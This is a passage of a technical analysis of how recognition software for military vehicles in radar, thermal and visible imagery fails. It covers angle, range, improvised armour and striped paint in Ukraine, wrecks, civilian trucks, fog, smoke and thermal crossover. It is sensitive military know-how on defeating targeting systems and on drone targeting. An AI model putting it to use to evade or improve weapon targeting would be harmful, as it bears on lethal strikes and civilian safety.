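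An off-centre position is probably an easier problem than a new viewing angle. Liu and colleagues moved each vehicle a random distance from the centre of its image, and the best networks trained on these images still scored 96% on the standard test. Engineers can produce such shifts from existing images, but shifting an image doesn't show the far side of a truck.

### Distance and pixels on the target

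The farther away a vehicle is, the fewer pixels it covers in a camera's image. A thermal camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 3 degrees covers a width of 2R × tan(1.5°) at a distance R, which is 52 metres at 1 kilometre and 157 metres at 3 kilometres. Seen from the side, a vehicle 7 metres long and 2.2 metres tall therefore measures 86 by 27 pixels at 1 kilometre and 29 by 9 pixels at 3 kilometres.

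John Johnson, a US Army scientist, developed the best-known criteria for how much detail is enough by testing human observers in the 1950s. To succeed half the time, they needed about one pair of light and dark lines across the target's smallest dimension to detect it, four to recognize its class (a tank, say) and 6.4 to identify its type. Each pair takes at least two pixels, so the minimum is about 2 pixels for detection, 8 for recognition and 13 for identification. If a target is 9 pixels high at 3 kilometres, an observer could tell a tank from a truck about half the time, but would usually fail to tell a T-72 from a T-62.

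A network can fail at longer ranges than it was trained on even when the target still covers enough pixels to be recognised. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) used thermal videos that the US Army had made of vehicles driving in circles in a desert, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres. They trained a standard detector, YOLOv5s, on four vehicles at 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres. It scored 99.4 mAP at those distances and 26.3 at 3.0 kilometres. A version they had modified to find small objects fell from 99.6 to 37.7. At 3.0 kilometres, the modified version did best on the T-72, at 62.2, and worst on a pickup truck, at 16.3, which Safdar and colleagues attributed to the tank's greater size and heat.

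A vehicle is only a sixth shorter in the image at 3.0 kilometres than at 2.5. The modified detector also trained on images randomly shrunk by up to 30%, enough to make a vehicle at 2.5 kilometres look as small as one at 3.6. Size alone is therefore a poor explanation for such a large fall. Safdar and colleagues also mention the change in clutter and the loss of detail. Leakage between video frames may also have inflated the scores at familiar distances.

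Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation*, trained a classifier on thermal videos from the same archive, but included every distance. It named ten vehicle types correctly 99.5% of the time at 3 kilometres and 93.6% at 5. The task was easier because the images were already cropped around each vehicle and resized to a common scale, and the test frames came from a random split. Even so, the result suggests that unfamiliarity contributed more to the collapse at 3 kilometres than a shortage of pixels did.

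### A different waveband

Neural networks that classify radar images lose less accuracy when the radar frequency changes than when the viewing angle does. Liu and colleagues trained networks on X-band images (9.6 GHz) and tested them on Ku-band images (14.6 GHz). The two best networks, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt, scored 89.2% and 88.4%, compared with about 96% on the standard test. Some of that loss may come from the smaller training set, which had 27,711 images instead of 68,091.

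The scattering model gives one reason why the change is mild. It multiplies the strength of each reflection by a power of the frequency that depends on the reflector's shape. Between these two bands, the echo from a corner of three plates grows by a factor of about 1.5, while the echo from a sphere stays the same. This changes the relative brightness of the points, but not necessarily their layout.

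The test was also fairly easy. The same drone carried antennas for both bands, so the two sets of images probably share their backgrounds, which a network could have used. Networks that processed the phase of the radar signal did worse. One of them, LDSF, fell from 88.2% on the standard test to 60.9%, although it had been among the better networks when the scene changed. Zhou and colleagues want radar recognition to handle different resolutions as well as different bands, but Liu and colleagues have not measured the effect of moving from a drone to a satellite with coarser images.

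A change from thermal to visible images is larger. Sami and colleagues had labelled mid-wave thermal images and unlabelled visible ones. They trained one network to translate thermal images into visible-looking ones and another to translate them back, with a penalty if translation lost the vehicle's class. The translated images kept their labels and could train a classifier for visible light. It reached 76.6% on real visible images, compared with 99.3% for a classifier trained on labelled visible images. From mid-wave to long-wave infrared, the method reached 80.0%, compared with 93.7%, on a test set of only about a hundred targets. Sami and colleagues don't report how the original thermal classifier did without adaptation, so the initial loss is unknown and these figures show only the gap that remained after adaptation.

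Accuracy rose sharply with a few labels, to 88.5% with labels on 1% of the visible images and to 97.1% with labels on 10%. These samples are larger than the percentages suggest. One per cent of a one-minute clip is 18 frames, so a random sample could include every vehicle at every distance.

### Sending unfamiliar angles to an analyst

The viewing angle of a radar image is normally known, so Shaya proposes that the software compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate type, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya has not tested this rule, but the published results allow a rough check.

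The rule would work well when every type lacks the same angle. It would have flagged the overhead images in Simpson's test and would catch all the images at the 45-degree gap, where three in four answers are wrong. The cut-off is harder to choose. If the rule referred only images with gaps of 30 degrees or more, it would let through those with 15-degree gaps, where the networks were wrong 43% of the time on average, and at least 58% of the time when the test angle was 60 degrees. ATRNet-STAR has no gaps smaller than 15 degrees to test.

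With a partial library, the rule's usefulness depends on which types count as candidates. Suppose the software checks only the type it has named. At the 45-degree gap, it gives about 90 of every 100 images of missing types the name of a type that does have images at that angle. The gap for the named type is zero, so the software passes all 90 wrong answers. It refers the other 10 or so, of which 9 are correct, so the rule would be worse than having no rule.

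If the software instead checks every type in the library, a single type with no images near that angle makes it refer every image taken there to the analyst, including images of the 30 well-covered types. This catches all the errors, but the analyst has to identify every vehicle seen from that angle. Checking only the five highest-scoring types might be a sensible compromise, but only if the true type is usually among them, which Shaya's results don't show. A simpler measure would be to list, beside each answer, the types for which the library has no images near that angle, so that the analyst at least knows which vehicles the software is likely to miss.

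Any version of the rule would miss some failures. When Shaya's network scored 22.8% in new scenes, the training and test images covered the same four depression angles. The azimuth test also had no gap in depression angle. A rule for azimuth would be difficult to apply because the software would have to estimate which way the tank is facing from the image, and Liu and colleagues warn that such estimates can be ambiguous. Distance poses a similar problem for a thermal camera, which doesn't measure it and would need a rangefinder or a map.

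## Modified, damaged and previously unseen vehicles

Recognition can also fail with a familiar sensor at a familiar angle because the vehicle differs from those in the training data. Crews weld on armour and repaint trucks, wrecks accumulate beside roads, and types appear that nobody had photographed. Researchers have measured how well radar networks recognize a T-72 that was missing from the training set, but those tanks were all in peacetime condition. Public evidence on how the cages, shells and stripes added to vehicles in the war in Ukraine affect recognition is mostly expert opinion.

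### Which cues survive

A cage and a coat of paint may make a truck equally unfamiliar in camera images, but paint hardly changes its radar image. The table lists the cues most likely to remain after each change. Its entries are inferred from how the sensors work, and individual vehicles will differ.

| Change | Visible light | Thermal infrared | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage, net or external fuel drums | Wheels, tracks and gun, where uncovered | Heat from exhaust and running gear | Overall length, echoes from uncovered parts |
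| "Turtle" shell (a metal shed built over a tank) | Lower wheels and tracks, perhaps the gun | Exhaust gas and warm tracks | Little beyond overall size |
| Missing turret, burnt hull | Hull outline and wheels | Hull outline, but no engine heat once cold | Echoes from the hull |
| New paint | Outline and size | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |
| Type absent from training | Parts shared with known types | A similar engine position, if any | Similar plates and corners, if any |

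Added metal affects radar most, because it can create new corners as well as hide old ones. Radar engineers express the strength of an echo as an area, the radar cross-section. For a perfect corner made of three triangular plates, its largest value is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²),

where a is the length of the edges that meet in the corner and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a corner with 10-centimetre edges has a cross-section of 0.44 square metres. With 30-centimetre edges it has 35 square metres, as much as a metal ball 6.7 metres across. Welded scrap is less exact than that, so its echoes are weaker, but a small bracket can still add a bright point to a tank's image.

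*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) describes radar images simulated from 3D models downloaded from the internet. The rear spoilers on the BTR-60 model were too high, which produced double reflections that were absent from images of the real vehicle.

A cage of thin bars lets most of a tank's heat radiation through. A turtle shell blocks the view of the engine deck, and the shell's temperature depends largely on the sun and the air.

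A tank that has lost its turret has also lost its gun and the tallest part of its outline. Its radar shadow is therefore shorter, but the hull and wheels may look much as before. In thermal images, a burning tank is far brighter than a running one, but a day or two later it has no engine heat and resembles an intact tank that has stood all night with its engine off.

Ordinary paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick and has almost no effect on a radar echo. Engine heat also remains visible in infrared, although dark stripes can become warmer than white ones in the sun. Paint can also create false targets. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. A painted aircraft has the right shape in visible light but lacks the heat and radar echo of a real one.

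### Tests on unfamiliar T-72s

MSTAR, a radar dataset from the 1990s, includes 11 individual T-72s, although the usual ten-class test has at most three. The tanks differ in details such as side skirts and fuel drums, so researchers can train a network on one T-72 and test it on others.

Camus and colleagues did this with real images of the three usual T-72s, known by their serial numbers 132, 812 and s7. The network had to choose among all ten MSTAR classes. They trained it 100 times and averaged the results:

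| Trained on | Tested on 132 | Tested on 812 | Tested on s7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 93.1% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| 812 | 72.0% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| s7 | 70.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

The network's average accuracy was 93.4% on the T-72 tank it had trained on and 71.6% on a different T-72, so its error rate more than quadrupled. For BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. In one BMP-2 pairing, however, the network did slightly better on the unfamiliar vehicle (81.9%) than on the familiar one (80.5%). With only three vehicles of each type, it is impossible to tell which differences in equipment reduced accuracy.

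Part of the drop in performance may be due to the background, since the familiar tank also appeared on familiar ground. The network was an old design that performed poorly even on familiar BMP-2s, and a stronger one might show a smaller drop.

Another older result is much better. *Semi-Supervised SAR ATR Framework with Transductive Auxiliary Segmentation* (2023) reports accuracies of 94.4% to 99.8% on five T-72s after training on a sixth T-72, and 86.6% to 99.0% on four more.

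The most likely reason for the difference is that the two tests offered different wrong answers. The four classes in the 2023 test were the T-72, the BMP-2 and two wheeled vehicles. The T-72 was the only tank, so the network could recognize it by features that most tanks share. The 2022 test also included the T-62, another tank, as a possible answer. The 2023 method is also transductive, which normally means it learns from the unlabelled test images, so the "unfamiliar" tanks may not have been entirely new to it.

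The networks behind these results are outdated, but a newer result supports the explanation. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated images made from one 3D model per class. They did not adjust the models to match the particular vehicles in MSTAR, so every real vehicle in the test was in effect a variant. The networks identified T-72s correctly 76.1% of the time and mistook them for T-62s 20.4% of the time, so about 85% of the errors on T-72s were confusions with the other tank.

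Results are hard to compare across papers because the tests vary and the same variants go by different names. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 kinds of extended test on MSTAR. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) labels five tanks "version variants", while the 2023 paper on semi-supervised learning lists the same five as configuration variants. Researchers still use these tests. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, trains on tank 132 and tests on 2,712 images of five others.

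Variety within a class makes recognition harder even when the network has trained on every vehicle. In Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's survey, methods averaged 99.1% accuracy when the ten-class test had one T-72 and one BMP-2, and 96.5% when it had three of each, all of them in the training set.

None of these tanks had a cage or a missing turret. An experiment at the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, reported in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, came a little closer to wartime modifications. Yu and Chopra altered 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, photographed them with a smartphone, and found that the changes degraded a neural network's performance. The models produced no engine heat and had no real terrain around them, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would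 be in the field.

### How vehicles changed in Ukraine

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Russian troops in rear areas fixed logs to their trucks as makeshift armour. As drones became a greater threat, both sides fitted increasingly elaborate cages, then nets and arrays of spikes, and covered some tanks with "turtle shells" (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article drawing on The Telegraph, also describes "dandelion" armour, made of flexible metal rods arranged like branches, and tanks with spinning cables to knock drones away.

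Logs along the side of a truck leave its cab visible, and a simple cage over a turret leaves the hull visible, but a turtle shell hides most of the features that distinguish a tank from a building. Improvised armour also varies between vehicles, so a network trained on photographs of one caged T-72 may not recognise another with different bars, nets and spikes. Such armour changes a vehicle more than the side skirts and fuel drums in MSTAR do, and nobody has published recognition accuracies for the same tanks before and after it was fitted.

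By August 2023 Russia was also laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a talk about AI and data that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to identify an aircraft from above. She gave no figures, but she was in a position to know of tests, so her remark is stronger evidence than a guess from photographs.

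### Striped trucks and AI-guided drones

Around the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian Ural and KamAZ trucks painted with bold stripes appeared on social media. Newdick describes two patterns, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the truck, including the wheels. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, which made a ship's course and speed harder to judge through a periscope.

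This time the aim was probably to fool software. Ukraine had stepped up drone strikes on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL. One of the drones was the Hornet, an American model reported to cost $6,000. An operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone completes the attack by itself.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training data would "certainly" affect a detector. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin who was also interviewed, thought the striped paint might be more effective than many people realize. In July, his Radionavigation Lab repeated the argument in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), writing that software may fail to recognize striped trucks because they are unlikely to be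 in its training data. No measurements of the paint's effect are public.

According to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, the camouflage's effect would depend on the quality of the drone's sensors and algorithms and on whether the drone combines ordinary cameras with thermal ones. Newdick thinks infrared sensors may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. Against a thermal camera, the Russians would need paint or covers that reduce the truck's heat signature.

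This disguise is probably much less likely to fool people than software. Humphreys said a human can easily detect it. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which Vesti.bg quotes, thought the stripes would have little effect on an operator, who might not even notice them through a thermal camera. Both judgements are plausible, but neither comes from an experiment in which people and software examined the same trucks. The published comparison of analysts with Maven concerned tanks in general, so it doesn't show how well either would identify the disguised trucks.

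If the paint doesn't fool people, it helps mainly when software searches the road before anyone looks at the video. Otherwise the stripes may make a truck easier to spot. Newdick says developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Humphreys expects retraining to take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that both sides were constantly adapting, but gave no details.

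Tochnyi, an open-source research group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg. That count can't show whether the paint works without figures for how many painted and plain trucks were on the roads and how many of each the drones flew past. An army could easily test the paint directly by painting half of a group of trucks, filming them all from the same drone on the same day, and comparing the detection rates.

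### A wrong name or no detection

Software can misidentify an unfamiliar vehicle or miss it entirely. If a detector finds the vehicle, misidentification is likely because a closed-set classifier must choose one of its known classes. An artillery officer looking for tanks may not care that a T-72 is labeled a T-62, but a newly delivered Ukrainian vehicle labeled as a Russian one may be attacked and its crew killed. Even when the label is wrong, the operator has a box on the screen to check.

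When a recognition system misses a vehicle, its operators have no detection to check. For example, if the threshold for reporting a detection is 0.50, a plain KamAZ truck with a confidence score of 0.85 appears on the screen, but a striped one with a score of 0.40 does not. Unless somebody watches the raw video, nobody records the error. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would make the striped truck appear, but the system would also report every bush and shed that scores above 0.35.

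A detector may miss a turtle tank because the tank looks like a shed, and detectors learn during training to ignore sheds as clutter. The tank's shell may look less like a farm building in radar and thermal images, especially if the tank is moving, so combining sensors could help.

The MSTAR tests on unfamiliar T-72s measure only how often a system misidentifies a vehicle, because every image already contains one. A detector on a drone has to find the tank first, and its performance could fall by much more or much less than the roughly 22 points that Camus and colleagues measured in 2022.

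Whether it is worse to miss a vehicle or misidentify it depends on how the system's output is used. If software warns a convoy about tanks ahead, a missed tank is usually worse than a false warning. If it selects targets for drones that attack without another human check, a misidentification can be worse than a miss. Scores meant to flag unknown classes may help with some misidentifications, but they can't recover a vehicle the detector has discarded as background.

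### Wrecks and civilian vehicles

Labeling a destroyed tank "T-72" may still be correct, but treating it as a live target is an error. Maven's algorithms had this problem in Ukraine in 2022. Even a very accurate classifier is almost certain to have it if its class list includes "tank" but not "destroyed tank".

Mistaking wrecks for working vehicles becomes a bigger problem as a war goes on, because wrecks accumulate. Suppose an area contains 20 working tanks and 60 wrecks, and the software reports 80% of the working tanks and half of the wrecks as live targets. Only 16 of its 46 reports, or 35%, would be correct. Sending a $6,000 drone to each of the 30 reported wrecks would cost $180,000. The commander might also overestimate the enemy's strength or conclude that earlier strikes had failed.

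In a scenario that Newdick quotes from earlier coverage, drones would avoid attacking wrecks by separating moving targets from still ones. This would work for trucks on a road, but tanks spend much of their time parked, so a rule that excluded everything stationary would also exclude tanks hidden in a tree line. Heat has a similar weakness, because a cold engine can belong to a wreck or to a working tank that is parked. Comparing new images with older ones would be more reliable for old wrecks, since a hull that has stood in the same field for a month is probably a wreck.

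Recognition software may mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Ural and KamAZ also build trucks for civilian customers, and RFE/RL notes that Ukrainian drones target supply trucks on roads shared by military and civilian traffic. It also names green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles as obvious cues for the software. These cues fail when a farmer's truck is green or a Russian crew has painted over the Z.

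De Cubber warned that a model trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses. But developers normally want a model to generalize so that it can recognize a repainted military bus. They need it to ignore changes that leave a vehicle military but detect the differences that make it civilian, which from the air may be no bigger than a marking on a door.

### Coarse and fine labels

One way to cope with modifications is to identify vehicles in less detail. Developers can train software to output "T-72B3", a modernized Russian version of the T-72, or only "tank" or "tracked armoured vehicle". Modifications are less likely to make the broader labels wrong. Suppose a network gives a tank fitted with a cage confidence scores of 0.45 for T-72, 0.38 for T-62, 0.12 for BMP-2 and 0.05 for truck. The highest score for a specific model is only 0.45, but the score for "tank" is 0.45 + 0.38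 = 0.83, and the score for "tracked armoured vehicle", which also includes the BMP-2, is 0.95.

The newest MSTAR results show the same pattern. In the 2025 test, the software identified 76.1% of T-72 images correctly and labeled 96.5% as one of the two tank types. When Camus and colleagues merged those types into a class called "main battle tanks", accuracy was 92.1%. Some improvement is guaranteed, because any answer that names the right type also falls in the right merged class. Merging all ten classes into "vehicle" would have raised accuracy to 100%, but made the software useless for telling vehicles apart.

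A coarse label also loses information a commander may need to tell friend from enemy before opening fire. "Tracked armoured vehicle" covers both the Bradleys that the United States gave to Ukraine and the Russian vehicles they fight. Even "T-72" doesn't identify a side in the war in Ukraine, because both armies use the tank. A T-72B3 is more likely to be Russian, although Ukraine has captured some. But it differs from older T-72s only in small features, such as the gunner's sight and the layout of the armour blocks, which a cage or net can easily cover. When crews modify their vehicles, the most specific labels therefore fail first, even though they are the most useful for identifying a vehicle's side.

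The same conflict arises between military and civilian trucks. Suppose a road has 10 military trucks and 190 civilian ones. A detector for the class "truck" might find all 200 whatever their paint, but only 5% of them would be military. A detector for military trucks that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones would report about 9 military and 4 civilian trucks, so roughly 70% of its reports would be right. If stripes cut its detection rate to 40%, it would find only 4 military trucks and still flag about 4 civilian ones, so about half of its reports would be wrong. Its developers could lower the threshold to find 9 military trucks again, but if that raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, the detector would also flag 19 civilian trucks.

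Newer models that link language with images let an operator describe a target instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, by the American engineering company Draper, describes a test in which such a model searched for unexploded shells and bombs in images from a drone flying only about 8 metres above an airfield. The operator could specify a shell's shape, colour and yellow markings instead of supplying thousands of training images. Draper says that the model found most of the ordnance but had some difficulty separating similar types. This is a developer's summary without accuracy figures, and shells on an open airfield are easier to find than tanks under nets. A text description can add a type that was absent from training, but the test suggests that distinguishing similar types will remain difficult.

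Software can also output both the vehicle's class and its type, for example "tank 0.83, perhaps T-72 0.45", and leave out the type when its score is too low. An analyst would then know that a tank is probably there but that its type is uncertain. To find out whose tank it is, the analyst would have to use its position, its movements or radio contact with friendly units.

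## Weather, dust, smoke and heat

Even an unmodified T-72 can be hard to recognize when fog, smoke or the time of day changes its image. Thick fog may hide the tank completely, and then no software can find it in the image. On a cold morning, a thermal image may still show all the details, but in a pattern of warm and cool patches that was absent from the training data. More varied training data could help only with the second problem, and a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show which problem caused it.

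### Haze, fog and contrast

A camera separates a vehicle from the ground by contrast, the difference in their brightness divided by the brightness of the ground. Droplets and dust in the air scatter some of the vehicle's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it, so contrast falls with distance R:

C = C₀ exp(−bR)

C₀ is the contrast close up, and b is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the air removes light from the beam. Visibility, V, is roughly the distance at which a black object against the horizon keeps 2% of its contrast. Setting exp(−bV) to 0.02 gives b = 3.9/V. At 1.5 kilometres, about 56% of the contrast remains when visibility is 10 kilometres, and about 5% when it is 2 kilometres.

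This formula describes a vehicle seen against the horizon. Most drones look down at ground that is darker than the sky, which makes the scattered daylight more harmful. The US Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986), a handbook for sensor designers, lists typical values of K, the brightness of the sky divided by that of the ground. With K included, the formula becomes

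C = C₀ / [1 + K(exp(bR) − 1)]

At 1.5 kilometres, with a visibility of 10 kilometres, it gives these results:

| Ground | K, clear sky | Contrast left | K, overcast | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow | 0.2 | 86% | 1 | 56% |
| Desert | 1.4 | 47% | 7 | 15% |
| Forest | 5 | 20% | 25 | 5% |

When visibility is 10 kilometres, a truck in front of a forest on a cloudy day keeps only a twentieth of its contrast, while a truck in a sunny desert keeps nearly half. A network trained on desert footage would therefore have to detect much fainter vehicles over a European forest, even without fog. Vehicles also keep more of their contrast when the sun is behind the camera.

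### Smoke and dust at different wavelengths

How strongly a particle scatters radiation depends on its size relative to the wavelength. Physicists express this as the scattering efficiency Q, the area over which the particle effectively removes radiation from the beam, divided by the area of its own cross-section. According to the Department of Defense handbook, Q is about 4 for a water droplet whose radius is close to the wavelength, and about 2 for much larger particles. For particles of radius r much smaller than the wavelength λ,

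Q = (8/3) (2πr/λ)⁴ [(n² − 1)/(n² + 2)]²,

where n is the refractive index. Because of the fourth power, doubling the wavelength cuts the scattering to a sixteenth.

The transmittance T, the share of the radiation that passes through a cloud, is

T = exp(−α × CL), with α = 3Q/(4ρr) for spheres of density ρ.

Here α is the mass extinction coefficient, the area that each gram of smoke blocks, and CL is the concentration of the smoke multiplied by the length of the path through it. For a smoke of water droplets with a radius of 0.5 micrometres, at 0.01 grams per cubic metre in a cloud 50 metres thick, CL is 0.5 grams per square metre. For green light, with a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres, Q is about 4 and α is 6 square metres per gram, so exp(−3), or 5%, of the light gets through. For thermal radiation at 10 micrometres, Q is at most about 0.001, and scattering removes less than 0.1% of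 the radiation. Radar waves 3.1 centimetres long pass almost unaffected.

The thermal result is too favourable because the calculation leaves out absorption, and because real smokes contain droplets of many sizes. Some smokes are also hot. According to the handbook, white phosphorus can produce bright spots in a thermal image that are hard to tell from targets.

Unlike the smoke, dust blocks thermal radiation about as well as visible light, because its particles are larger. For soil particles with a radius of 20 micrometres and a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre, Q is about 2 for both green light and thermal radiation, and α is 0.03. Blocking 95% of the light takes 100 grams of dust per square metre, 200 times as much as with the smoke, but this also blocks about 95% of the thermal radiation. According to the handbook, losses from blowing dust are only slightly lower in the thermal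 bands than in visible light, and insignificant for radar.

A thermal camera can work well through a smokescreen of fine oil droplets but poorly through the dust behind a tank column. Fog also affects both thermal and visible-light cameras, because its droplets range from about 1 to 100 micrometres. Thermal imagers are fairly insensitive to haze but lose range in humid air, so a visibility forecast does not reliably predict how far they will work.

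Heat shimmer, the turbulence in air above warm ground, blurs fine detail most at midday and least shortly before dawn and after sunset. These calmer periods fall close to the hours when a thermal camera may record little contrast.

### Thermal crossover and reversal

A thermal imager can distinguish a vehicle from the ground only if their apparent temperatures differ. The vehicle and the ground both warm up in the sun and cool at night, but at different rates, so their temperatures usually cross at least twice a day. Around each crossing, called thermal crossover, the vehicle can be hard to see against the ground.

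*Comparison of the Inversion Periods for Polarimetric and Conventional Long-wave IR Imagery* (Felton, Gurton and colleagues, 2009) describes measurements by US Army researchers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. They took images of two military vehicles every ten minutes from 12 to 15 May, from a tower about half a kilometre away. For each image, they calculated the difference in average brightness between the vehicle and the grass or trees.

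The sun rose at about 05:00 and set at about 20:00. On 13 May, one vehicle lost contrast with the grass at 07:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and with the trees at 08:00 and 21:00. These crossovers came one to five hours after sunrise or sunset, and a vehicle that had no contrast with the grass could still stand out against the trees. The researchers found that a crossover could affect contrast for up to two hours. The second vehicle had low contrast for much longer that day, from midnight until 09:00.

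Weather disrupted this cycle. Light rain on 14 May wetted every surface and evened out the apparent temperatures. When the clouds parted at 15:00, the vehicle and its surroundings warmed at different rates, so contrast fell before it improved. Thick fog arrived at 05:30 the next morning and removed all contrast until just after 08:00.

Measurements of two vehicles during one week in May can't predict when vehicles will match the temperature of their background in a winter war. The averages also hide temperature differences within each vehicle. A vehicle with a warm roof and a cold side can have the same average temperature as grass and still be easy to see.

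After a crossover, contrast normally returns with the opposite sign. Felton and colleagues used absolute differences, so their graphs don't show whether the target or the background was warmer. In an invented example, a tank's hull is at 35 °C and the grass at 25 °C at 15:00, so the tank looks bright against a dark background. At 04:00 the hull is at 8 °C and the grass at 11 °C, so the tank looks dark against a bright background.

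Reversed contrast can mislead software more than faint contrast does. Suppose a simple linear filter subtracts the average brightness from an image to give x, then computes a score w·x, where the weights w describe a tank brighter than its background. A clear image scores +6, and the same image at half the contrast scores +3. If the contrast reverses, so that the tank is darker than its background, x becomes −x and the score becomes −6, which counts as strong evidence against a tank. A neural network has many filters and can learn both patterns, but only if it trains on both.

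A running engine changes only part of a vehicle's heat pattern. The engine is at the back of a T-72 and at the front of a BMP-2, so the warm end helps to tell them apart until the engines cool. On a sunny day, the warmest part of either vehicle may be its east side in the morning and its west side by late afternoon. A network trained only on running vehicles could mistake the sun-warmed front plate of a parked T-72 for a front engine and classify the tank as a BMP-2.

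### Infrared tests by day and night

*Thermal infrared image based vehicle detection in low-level illumination conditions* (2022), a study of driver assistance, uses a network to turn thermal images into daytime colour images, in which existing detectors can find vehicles. The network learns from pairs of thermal and colour images taken by day. According to the study, it may perform poorly at night because thermal images look distinctly different then.

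The main public source of data on military vehicles is the US Army's archive of thermal videos. It includes day and night footage, according to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020).

Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao trained a classifier on these videos in *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), and it was more than 99% accurate at every distance from 1 to 4 kilometres.

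Those results don't show how well a classifier trained only on daytime frames works at night, because Sami and colleagues split the frames at random and so probably trained theirs on both day and night frames. Training on the day videos and testing on the night ones would measure this without new filming. Safdar and colleagues used the same archive for their detector and claim it is more robust to changes in illumination. The same split would be a good test of that claim.

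The archive also contains only moving vehicles, whose engines were presumably warm. Splitting the videos differently into training and test sets can't fix this gap. A network trained on them has never processed an image of a tank that has stood under a camouflage net all night with its engine off.

### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

Low contrast destroys little information unless the camera's noise is large by comparison. Suppose a tank and the grass around it differ by 100 grey levels in clear air and by 5 in fog. Software can restore the difference by multiplying it by 20, but this also multiplies the noise. Noise of 0.5 levels becomes 10, and the tank still stands out. Noise of 5 levels becomes 100, as large as the restored difference, and a single pixel is then nearly useless for telling tank from grass.

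As fog thickens, large shapes stay visible to software longer than small ones because it can average over more pixels. Averaging the 200 pixels of a hull reduces random noise by a factor of √200, or about 14, while averaging the 4 pixels of a road wheel only halves it. The wheels and the gun therefore disappear before the hull, and software may still detect a vehicle after it can no longer identify the type. The Department of Defense handbook describes the last stage, in which a thermal sensor can resolve only bright and dark spots.

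Let A_clear be a model's accuracy in clear air, A_fog its accuracy in fog, and A* the best accuracy that any method could reach on the same foggy images. The total loss then has two parts:

A_clear − A_fog = (A_clear − A*) + (A* − A_fog)

The first bracket is the loss that no training can recover, and the second is the loss due to the model. Nobody can measure A* directly, but any accuracy achieved on the foggy images is a lower bound for it. Researchers can find such a bound by training the same kind of network on other foggy images and testing it on these, or by asking people to name the vehicles.

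Suppose the original model scores 95% in clear air and 40% in fog. On the same foggy images, a network trained in fog scores 75% and human observers score 80%, so A*, the highest accuracy the images allow, is at least 80%. Of the 55 points lost, at least 40 are recoverable in principle and at most 15 are unrecoverable. If the people and the fog-trained network had also scored 40%, that would not prove the information was missing, because it might be present in a form that neither could use.

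For a fair comparison, the fog-trained network needs about as many training images as the original. Its training and test images should come from different days and sites, because otherwise it may recognize the background instead of the target. The people should work from the same single images as the software, without a map or the rest of the video. Maven's low accuracy in snow can't be broken down this way, because the published score for human analysts is not specific to snow.

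The National Academies warn that a little extra sensor noise, perhaps invisible to a person, can confuse an AI system. If people can still name the vehicle easily, no special experiment is needed to show that the information is in the image and the fault is in the model.

Some engineers try to clean up an image before detection. This can't put back what the fog removed. If Y is the vehicle's class, X the image and g any processing that uses only the image, information theory gives

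I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Cleaning can still help a detector trained in clear air, by making foggy images look more like its training images. The danger is that a restoration network fills in a plausible set of road wheels where the original image had only blur.

*Degraded Infrared Small Object Detection via Degradation-Adapted Physics-Guided Restoration* (2026) combines restoration with detection and provides 128,000 pairs of thermal images for testing it. Each clean image has a copy with simulated fog and uneven sensor response, at three levels of intensity. The objects and backgrounds in each pair are identical, so the pairs work well for measuring how much a network trained on degraded images recovers. They are less useful for ground combat, since 120,582 of the 130,790 labelled objects are aircraft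 and the rest are ships.

More frames or another kind of measurement may supply information missing from one image. If a vehicle and the camera stay still, averaging 25 video frames cuts random noise to a fifth. The camera at Picatinny also measured polarization, the direction in which the waves vibrate, which differs between smooth metal and grass. During most crossovers, at least part of the vehicle still had contrast in the polarization images. But clouds reduced this contrast, as did a truck parked about 5 metres from one of the vehicles, and the thick fog removed it as well.

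### Simulated and real weather

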